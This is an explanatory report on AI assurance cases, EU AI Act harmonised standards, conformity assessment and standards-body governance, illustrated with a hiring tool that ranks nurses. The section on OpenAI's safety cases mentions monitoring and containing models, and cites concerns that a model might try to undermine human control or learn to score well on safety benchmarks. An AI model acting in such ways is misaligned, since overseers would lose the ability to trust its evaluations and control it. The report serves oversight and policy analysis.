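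One remedy is to have someone independent challenge the case. For the ranking tool, a union could look for qualified women whom the tool ranked low, or a Z-Inspection team could examine the employer's claims. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, consider assurance cases suitable for AI but say the cases need a common template and vocabulary so that assessors can understand and challenge the logic. A critic also needs access to the evidence and time to examine it, and whoever wrote the case has to answer the objections.

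The author can also record counter-evidence in the case. If an earlier version of the tool had a gap of nine points, the employer should say so and explain what changed. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to focus attention on danger. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues. Some AI researchers have proposed reviewing a risk case alongside each safety case. A list of unresolved objections in an ordinary case could serve much the same purpose.

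Both remedies depend on someone keeping the case up to date. Bisconti and Galisai would have the provider update it whenever the system is retrained or its data handling or operating conditions change, with a rule set in advance for when to repeat the evaluation. The employer could rerun the test for each new version of the ranking tool and repeat the consultation only when the criteria or the use of the tool changed.

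Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This reply is persuasive when the team starts the case early and lets it influence decisions, but much less so when someone writes the case the week before release.

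### OpenAI's safety cases

Feakins and colleagues say that much of the existing work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates too much on the decision to release a model. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not just because the aircraft did not crash in tests. A developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong therefore has only part of a safety case.

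OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards that such a case could cite: closed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after public release.

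According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI was already introducing the September guidelines internally when it published them. The documentation has to cover how the developers train the model to behave as intended, how they keep it inside a closed environment and how they monitor it. In a dissenting report, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

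These rules cover independent challenge, counter-evidence and revision. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, so the outside check depends on what auditors can see and how well they can judge it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on that benchmark. The employer with the ranking tool has an easier task, because it can count how many qualified women the tool selected and ask nurses whether the criteria make sense.

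## When does meeting a standard count as meeting the law?

Readers of an assurance case have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. But under EU law, if a company follows certain European standards, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements those standards cover. In October 2026, only one standard had this effect for high-risk AI systems, which include the ranking tool.

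### From a request to a presumption

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives few technical details. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, and each one goes through five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards and names the legal requirements they should cover. In May 2023 it sent CEN and CENELEC its request for the AI Act. The ten areas include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
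2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not take part in the drafting.
3. The committee adds an annex that maps the standard's clauses to articles of the law. According to Bisconti and Galisai, independent consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise this mapping.
4. National standards bodies comment on the draft during a public enquiry and later vote on the final text.
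5. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it finds that the standard reflects the law accurately, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation creates the presumption of conformity. Before a standard is cited, a company that follows it fully gets no legal benefit from doing so.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an authority suspects that the vendor of the ranking tool keeps too few logs. If the vendor followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to show that the logs still fall short of the law. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the vendor may use its own method instead, but it then has to defend that method itself.

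The authority can still disprove the presumption that a vendor meets the law. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a vendor that follows a standard on logging gets no presumption on accuracy. A vendor that follows only half of a standard can rely on it only for what that half covers. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, which leaves part of it without legal effect.

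### The first standard to get through

EN 18286:2026 specifies a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies, could comment alongside the national bodies. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC standard. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October.

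The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Providers need procedures for design, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also specify which tests they will carry out before, during and after development, and how often. Annex ZA maps the standard's clauses to the Act.

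The legal basis for extending the presumption of conformity to Article 17 is not entirely clear. In its revised request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Before the citation, Smith wrote that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The 2026 amendment to the Act supports including Article 17, because it refers to a presumption of conformity with the obligations in the part of the Act that contains that article.

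Even on that reading, the presumption covers only the vendor's procedures. If they met EN 18286, the authorities would presume that the vendor complied with Article 17, but they could still find that its tool ranks people too inaccurately to meet Article 15.

The October 2025 draft standard from CEN-CENELEC also covers ethical assessment, with explicit requirements to address risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. But its procedures for consulting interested parties about those rights are in an informative annex, so a vendor could conform without following them.

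### Why not ISO/IEC 42001?

The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. European standards bodies otherwise prefer to adopt international standards where they can.

The two standards use the word "system" for much the same things, such as policies, responsibilities and reviews, but they direct them at different ends:

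| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Managing AI in line with the organisation's own objectives | Complying with a provider's duties under the AI Act |
| Who it is for | Organisations that provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Controls | The organisation chooses them and justifies its choice | The provider cannot pick freely from a list |
| Presumption of conformity | None | For Article 17 |

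The third row accounts for much of the problem. According to Smith, a harmonised standard must not leave the choice of controls to the provider. Otherwise, a provider could be presumed to meet a legal duty while leaving out the measures needed to meet it.

The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that shows which of its clauses correspond to those in ISO/IEC 42001, and another for ISO 9001. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could keep its document control and internal audits, then add what the Act requires, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance.

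### The standards still missing

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the remaining standards were still under development. The main drafts listed by Portail Qualité correspond to these articles:

| Article of the Act | Subject | Draft |
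|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 |
| 10 | Bias | prEN 18283 |
| 12 | Logging | prEN 18229-1 |
| 13 | Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
| 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

A vendor can use these drafts to prepare, but they give it no presumption of conformity and their requirements may change. One European draft covers evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, which doesn't apply to the ranking tool because it reads job applications. ISO and IEC are working on a standard for evaluating systems that process language, but an international standard can give a presumption only after European adoption and citation.

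The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

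These dates apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission could adopt common specifications, its own technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. Without standards or common specifications, the vendor would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for ranking nurses, and defend its answer if an authority asked.

Systems already on the market get further relief. If the vendor sells the ranking tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to it until the vendor significantly changes its design. A vendor that updates its model every few months may not keep this exemption for long, but the vendor will usually be the first to decide whether an update is significant. The rule also gives vendors a reason to delay significant improvements, including ones that reduce bias. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption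 ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### Two routes to market

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. Article 43 provides two main routes, and the system's use determines which one applies.

Under internal control, the provider assesses itself, while the other route requires assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated as competent and independent enough to assess certain types of system. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Annex VII of the Act also gives it access to the training and test data and lets it run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable duty to test the product.

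| Use of the AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses internal control |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

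For biometric systems, a standard can therefore affect who does the checking as well as what they check. A maker of face recognition software cannot choose internal control while the necessary standards and common specifications are missing. Under a special rule in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for police and immigration authorities.

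Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Under a transitional arrangement, notified bodies that already assess these products can also assess the AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

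### The ranking tool's route

Hiring is one of the uses for which the Act prescribes internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor must first check its quality management system against Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. Finally, it checks that the tool's design process and planned monitoring match that documentation.

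If everything is in order, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the tool and registers it in an EU database. This is a first-party assessment despite the official-looking mark, because nobody outside the firm has to examine the tool before an employer uses it.

The vendor could not ask a notified body to do the assessment under the Act instead. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Of the uses in Annex III, the list covers only three kinds of biometric system. The vendor can still hire a laboratory or a certification body, but this is voluntary and does not change the legal procedure.

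Outsiders come in later, if at all:

- **The employer** can ask for test results before it buys, though it may need a contract to get them.
- **A market surveillance authority** can demand the documentation and investigate the tool, for instance after a complaint.
- **An equality body** can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when it needs them for its work. The amendment requires the authority to request them from the vendor or the employer if necessary.

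The vendor may depend on another company to supply the language model for the summaries. The amended Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. A breach can lead to a fine. This puts the vendor in a stronger position than under IEEE 7000, where a supplier could refuse. The exemption for free and open-source components leaves some gaps.

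Practical reasons favor internal control. The vendor knows its own tool best, and notified bodies would have little to measure a hiring tool against while the standards are unfinished. Sending every hiring tool to a small number of assessors could also delay useful updates. But the presumption of conformity is weaker evidence when nobody else checks the claim behind it. The vendor decides whether it has followed EN 18286, then uses that decision to support its claim to meet Article 17. An authority can dispute both if it investigates, but it may never do so. An employer that wants more than the vendor's word could ask for an independent audit against EN 18286 and a test of the tool on the employer's own job applications.

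### Checking a system that keeps changing

A conformity assessment before sale cannot cover what happens to the ranking tool afterwards. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. Under it, the company converts legal and other requirements into metrics and machine-readable rules, and software automatically collects evidence and reports on it. The requirements can concern quality, safety, security, transparency or governance.

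ETSI says that providers and auditors can use this framework to detect failures "in real time". That is feasible for only some properties of the ranking tool. Software can count missing pages within seconds, but the employer may need a year to find out whether the nurses it hired are any good. Bisconti and Galisai usefully distinguish between what a company can monitor continuously, what needs a structured test from time to time, and which changes call for a formal reassessment. They point out that a full evaluation after every change could cost too much.

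The vendor might divide the work like this:

| Measurement | How often | Who acts on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications that lose a page | Continuously | The engineer on duty repairs the upload page |
| Selection rates for men and women | Every month | An analyst checks whether chance could explain the gap, then informs the employer |
| Errors in the licence check, on newly labelled applications | Before each release | The release manager blocks the update |
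| Job performance of high scorers | Every year | The product's director decides whether to retrain or withdraw the tool |

Measuring more often also produces more false alarms. If a rule gives a false alarm on 1% of days, the vendor can expect two or three in 250 working days. With ten such rules, it can expect 25. Staff who investigate a false alarm every other week may start to ignore alarms, so the vendor has to account for the number of checks when it sets its limits.

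The Act makes the provider responsible for correcting a system that no longer conforms, and for withdrawing it if necessary. A dashboard does not change this. If the alarm goes only to the vendor, the employer may keep using a faulty ranking for weeks, so the contract should say when the vendor must tell the employer.

TS 104 008 does not give a presumption of conformity. ETSI is a recognised European standards body, but the Commission addressed its request for standards on high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC, and it has not cited TS 104 008. ETSI presents the specification as support for the Act's duty to monitor systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on that duty, with a voluntary template for a monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

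### Why AI resists product-style standards

The delays are partly a matter of committee work, but Bisconti and Galisai argue in their February 2026 paper that AI is also unusually hard to standardise. A standard for a physical product usually describes a stable test that two laboratories can carry out with the same result. The varying outputs and drift described earlier make such a test hard to write for AI. Bisconti and Galisai add three more obstacles:

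- Providers may not own or fully understand the data that shape a model's behaviour.
- Benchmarks can reward superficial patterns, and small changes in the data can cause a large drop in performance.
- Engineers often cannot explain a model's workings well enough to prove it safe, so they have to rely on tests and statistics.

They deal with varying outputs by counting two laboratories' results as reproducible if the measured properties stay within stated limits, even when the outputs differ. For the ranking tool, one laboratory might find that it misreads 3.1% of nursing licences and another 2.8%, with different applicants affected. A standard could treat these results as agreeing if it had specified in advance how much variation to allow. The laboratories would report confidence intervals, and the vendor would supply a test environment where others could repeat the work.

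Another reason against a single error limit for all AI is that AI is usually one component of a larger system. A program that predicts when a machine will fail has little direct effect. The danger depends on how operators interpret its warnings and whether they have learned from false alarms to ignore them. Similarly, a mistake by the ranking tool matters more if recruiters read only the top 20 applications than if they read them all.

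Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose two layers. General standards would specify test methods, processes and the form of the evidence. Sector profiles would add measures, operating conditions and thresholds for a particular use. A general standard might describe how to measure calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A profile for hospital triage could require a minimum sensitivity and good calibration in each demographic group, while a profile for railways would use the same tests with different thresholds.

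A profile for hiring nurses could include the narrow limit on licence checks suggested earlier. This would avoid the main objections to putting pass marks in standards.

The proposal would be easier to carry out in medicine or rail transport, where regulators already have safety limits and experts used to setting them, than in recruitment, which has less to build on. A committee could probably agree on an error rate for licence checks, but to limit the gap between men and women it would have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. That choice is as much political as technical, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) already calls for more openness about how the standards are developed. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that with two layers, the authority for a sector and the authority for AI could each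 assume that the other was checking something.

The 2026 amendment takes a small step in this direction by requiring the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law on their products at the same time. This could help a maker of medical devices but not the vendor of the ranking tool, because the requirement concerns regulated products, which do not include hiring software.

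### Credit for a framework in Texas

A legislature can also reward companies for following a framework without having to link each of its clauses to a legal duty. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, among other things. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risks.

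No Texas authority has to review the framework and publish a citation before a vendor can rely on it. The vendor could therefore argue that its ISO/IEC 42001 management system qualifies, although the same system gives it no presumption of conformity in the EU. The Texas defence applies only when the vendor faces liability for a violation, whereas a European vendor can use the presumption from the start to support its claim that it meets the law.

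## How do the standards bodies differ?

The vendor of the ranking tool can draw on documents from five main sources: ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, IEEE, ETSI and NIST. These sources differ a good deal in who writes their documents, who approves them and who can read them. The differences matter because some European standards gain legal weight when the European Commission cites them.

| | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC | IEEE | ETSI | NIST |
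|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | National standards bodies, one vote each | National standards bodies, weighted by population | Individual experts, or organisations in some projects | Member companies, governments and others; national bodies for European Standards | Nobody; staff decide after public comment |
| What it mainly assesses | Management systems, software quality, test methods | What the AI Act requires of providers and systems | Design processes | Security, continuous conformity | Risks, and how models behave |
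| Ethics | Impact assessment and general guidance | Fundamental rights; competence of ethicists | A method for finding values; fixed criteria in CertifAIEd | No separate method | Lists traits of trustworthy AI, such as fairness |
| Testing | Detailed methods, no pass marks | Adopts ISO/IEC methods and writes its own for the Act | Little, apart from data for bias checks | Automatic measurement during use | Detailed methods for benchmarks and trials |
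| Certification | By independent bodies, against ISO/IEC 42001 | By independent bodies, where a standard allows it | IEEE's own programme | No AI programme of its own | None |
| Cost of reading | About 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001 | Each national body sets its price | Free for IEEE 7000 and some others | Free | Free |

### Countries, companies and individuals

At ISO and IEC, a draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC count both the number of national bodies in favour and the population of their countries, so Germany's vote carries more weight than Malta's.

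An engineer at the vendor who wants to change an ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC draft therefore has to join a national committee and persuade it. At IEEE, the same engineer could join the ballot group for a standard and vote as an individual. Three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and three-quarters of those who vote yes or no must approve. At ETSI, the vendor could become a member and help approve technical specifications such as TS 104 008. But since a 2022 change in EU law, only national bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests, including at ETSI. NIST is a government agency and holds no vote. The engineer can send it comments, and its staff decide what to do with them.

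National voting makes it harder for one company to get its preferred text approved, because the company has to persuade many committees that also hear from its competitors and critics. But a multinational can put an employee on the committee of every country where it has an office, and some national committees have only a few active members.

The five bodies' documents are all voluntary in themselves, but their contents differ. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, and an auditor can find that a vendor has broken one. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, describes desirable outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets the firm choose among them. If a vendor says it "follows NIST", an employer should ask which outcomes it chose and what it did about them, because nobody issues a certificate that shows this.

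NIST's approach is faster. It published several drafts on evaluation in 2026, while a European standard takes six years on average, according to the Commission's estimate in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). For something as new as AI agents, vendors may have only voluntary guidance for some time.

### How a text moves from one body to another

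The Vienna agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt agreement links IEC with CENELEC. *Feedback on the revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012 & the Standardisation Strategy*, by the industry association Eurosmart, names these agreements as the main channels of cooperation between the international and European bodies. One side leads the drafting, and both can vote on the same text at the same time. If the text passes in Europe, it gets "EN" in front of its international number. Unlike ISO's members, CEN and CENELEC's members must then publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

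JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, relies on this arrangement for some of its work. ISO/IEC lead the work on logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and on testing the robustness of neural networks, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union body.

The committee also put ISO/IEC 42001 out for comment in November 2025, for direct adoption as a European standard. This could confuse buyers, because an "EN ISO/IEC 42001" certificate would look more official in Europe, but ETUC expects EN 18286 to serve as the harmonised standard. "EN" shows that the European bodies have adopted a text, and a buyer has to check the Official Journal to find out whether it has any legal effect.

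Individual experts, rather than national delegations, wrote and approved IEEE 7000, the process for building values into a design. The delegations accepted it later, under a partnership agreement that lets IEEE submit finished standards to ISO for a fast-track vote by national bodies. IEEE now offers its edition for free, while ISO sells the edition it adopted, so the IEEE edition is the one to look for first.

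### Two meanings of "risk"

Even when bodies share texts, they can use the same word differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, while the EU AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission cites "foundational differences" over this concept as one reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's quality management standard.

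A vendor that follows both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, which supports the Act, can get two different answers from one list of risks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to consider consequences for individuals as well as for itself, but lets it decide how much each should count. Suppose the vendor scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and each kind of consequence from 0 to 5, and gives the two kinds equal weight:

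| Risk | Likelihood | Damage to vendor | Harm to applicants | Likelihood × average consequence | Likelihood × harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival copies the scoring method | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The tool marks down career breaks | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 | 12 |

If the vendor's policy is to accept any risk that scores below 8, it will protect its scoring method but will not change how it treats career breaks. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might question the weights but has no fixed rule against them. The Act does not cover the risk from the rival. It requires the vendor to reduce the harm to applicants as far as is technically feasible before accepting what remains, and the vendor cannot offset that harm with higher sales.

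The vendor can keep one list instead of two systems, as long as it records harm to people in a separate column and uses only that column for decisions under the Act.

### Who sits on the European committee?

Some of JTC 21's decisions are about values. For example, it made the consultation procedures optional in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. Critics object that private bodies should not make such decisions, especially if the companies that will have to follow the standard dominate the committee.

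Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies business lobbying, examined the committee's membership in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). It found that 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

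The European Commission responded with a different count, from a survey that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check them.

The two counts may differ because they classify consultants differently. The Observatory's 55% is about 79 people. If only eight of them had described themselves as "independent" in the survey, the business share would have fallen just below half. The counts may also cover different people, since one was based on members and the other on a questionnaire. Neither measures influence. An engineer whose employer pays for two days of committee work a week can usually achieve more than a volunteer who reads the drafts in their spare time.

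Publishing the experts' affiliations would help settle this, but CEN-CENELEC's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing other attendees' identities or employers when using information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes.

Defenders of the system point out that national bodies, rather than companies, vote on the final text, and that anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry. Consumers, trade unions and small firms also have representatives. ETUC reports that these representatives attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, which had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. Several other non-profit groups also attended, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

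Among these representatives, Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC has chaired the inclusiveness task group since it began in 2023. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. It contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

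The EU helps to pay for this. According to the Commission, average yearly funding is €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental body ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to construction products. These groups can attend and comment, but they can't vote on the final standard.

The Commission also argues that the work needs people from industry, who know the technology and will have to apply the standards. Its own expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and the same rule at JTC 21 would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The need for industry expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, but a weak reason to keep their employees' names or affiliations secret, because publishing an affiliation does not exclude anybody. The Commission is also concerned that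 publishing the committee's documents could harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, which depend on selling standards.

### Can people read the standards that support the law?

CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through their national members, and the same text can cost several times as much in one country as in another. A rejected applicant may have to buy the standard to find out what the vendor should have done.

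In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people's interest in knowing the law outweighs the commercial interest in keeping the texts behind a paywall. The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted.

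The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. By this reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since it was cited in 2026. The ruling does not cover the unfinished standards on bias and datasets, or ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not cited for the Act.

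Standards bodies fund their committees by selling standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025) support "free readability" of harmonised standards but want to keep their copyright. If sales fall, the committees will need other funding. Public funding would fit the idea that these texts are law. Charging committee members higher fees would also make the texts free, but it could drive out small firms and charities, and critics already complain that too few of them take part.

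The Commission proposed a new regulation on standards on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EUbusiness reports that it would create repositories where people can read, free of charge, standards developed under EU law. It would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and cut the average development time from six years to four. CEN and CENELEC want wider access to come with protection for copyright and "sustainable financing". SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, calls for stronger representation of small firms than the proposal offers. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

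### What the Ombudsman decided

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the Observatory's complaint in September 2025 (Anjinho, 2025). The dispute soon centred on the agendas, minutes and lists of participants that the Observatory wanted. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on these documents.

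The Commission replied that it supervises the process closely even though it does not write the standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission often uses outside consultants to check finished standards, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

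The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman said that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement on 27 November presented this as a request to the Commission. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on suggestions, so the Observatory has gained some support but no right to see the minutes.

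This outcome seems fair on supervision. The Commission can catch a standard that falls short of the law in its review. That review is less useful where the law allows several answers and the committee picks one, such as a measure of bias that suits the vendors. To judge such a choice, outsiders would need the minutes, which show which alternatives the committee rejected and who argued against them.

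### Skipping the final vote

In October 2025, with the standards for the AI Act already late, CEN and CENELEC adopted "exceptional" measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee, JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a standard passed its enquiry, the bodies could publish it without the usual formal vote. JTC 21 would then address the comments in the next version instead of before publication.

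The reason for this was that the Act's high-risk duties were then still due to start in August 2026. The Commission supported the decision and, as ETUC reports, blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which more rounds of discussion would not fix. CEN and CENELEC kept some safeguards. The working groups still see and can comment on each draft, the enquiry remains open to everyone, and the Commission planned to check each draft before the enquiry instead of waiting until the end.

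Losing the vote may matter less than letting the committee leave comments for later, since national bodies can only accept or reject a text at the voting stage. Suppose a union points out during the enquiry that a draft on bias leaves out people with career breaks. The committee could agree and still publish the draft unchanged. If the Commission then cited it, vendors could rely on the faulty version until the next one replaced it. The small drafting group makes this worse because fewer people will have had a chance to notice the problem earlier.

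Skipping the formal vote also saves only a modest amount of time. EN 18286 did have a formal vote, which closed 20 weeks after its enquiry. The EU has since postponed the duties for hiring tools to December 2027, which gives the committee more time than a formal vote would normally take. Vendors need some of that time to put the standards into practice, so there is still a case for speed. That case is fairly strong for a technical matter such as the format of log files, where a mistake can be corrected in the next version. For standards on bias or fundamental rights, the committee would do better to spend the extra months answering the comments.

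## What happens when organisations adopt these frameworks?

Microsoft, Google and Samsung hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but nobody appears to have published a reliable count of certificates worldwide. There is more evidence about what firms expect to pay to adopt such frameworks than about whether doing so improves their AI systems.

### How many organisations hold a certificate?

Certification figures usually come from the ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid certificates for ISO's management system standards. The summary in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The *Relazione e bilancio 2025* (2026) of Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, counts 10,203 Italian sites with information security certificates at the end of 2025, but its table has no row for AI. In Britain, UKAS has finished its pilot programme for ISO/IEC 42001 and lists the certification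 bodies it has accredited, but does not say how many firms they have certified.

The Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC approved its first two certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026. These two had certified four organisations by 31 March, according to ISMS-AC's annual report, *2025年度 事業報告書* (2026). The four do not include Japanese firms certified by bodies accredited abroad. By comparison, bodies accredited by ISMS-AC had certified 8,470 organisations for information security. A report by the Japanese government agency IPA, *「AI 時代のルール（法・標準）とソフトウェアエンジニアリングに関する共同調査研究」別冊 3*, mentions about 40 certified firms in January 2026, apparently across several countries, but gives no source.

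Figures from certifiers can sound much larger. BSI reports that 26% of organisations are "taking steps to align" with the standard, but a firm could say this after only sending one employee on a course.

New certification schemes normally have few certified organisations. Slides from ISMS-AC (2026) show that Japan's information security scheme had 144 at the end of its first year and took until 2025 to pass 8,000. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language model applications, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

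Future counts will also need careful reading. In Italy, the number of sites with management system certificates rose by 15.3% in 2025, the number of certificates by 10.8% and the number of certified companies by 8.4%. A company with five certified offices counts once or five times, depending on the measure. Some AI certificates may also be missing from accreditation bodies' figures, because the certifier SGS began issuing its own before ISO published the standard.

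### The usual steps inside a firm

Certifiers recommend much the same start. The Irish standards authority, NSAI, tells firms to study the standard and then compare their current practice with it. BSI adds that senior leaders should commit themselves first, since they control the budget, and that the firm should map where it uses AI before it looks for gaps. The later steps follow from what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. For the employer that bought the ranking tool, the whole sequence might run like this:

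1. **Inventory.** The employer lists its AI systems and its role in each, such as user or developer. Besides the ranking tool, it finds a chatbot on its careers page that nobody in head office knew about.
2. **Gap analysis.** It compares its existing controls with the standard. It already has an information security certificate, so it has internal audits and document control, but it has never done an impact assessment.
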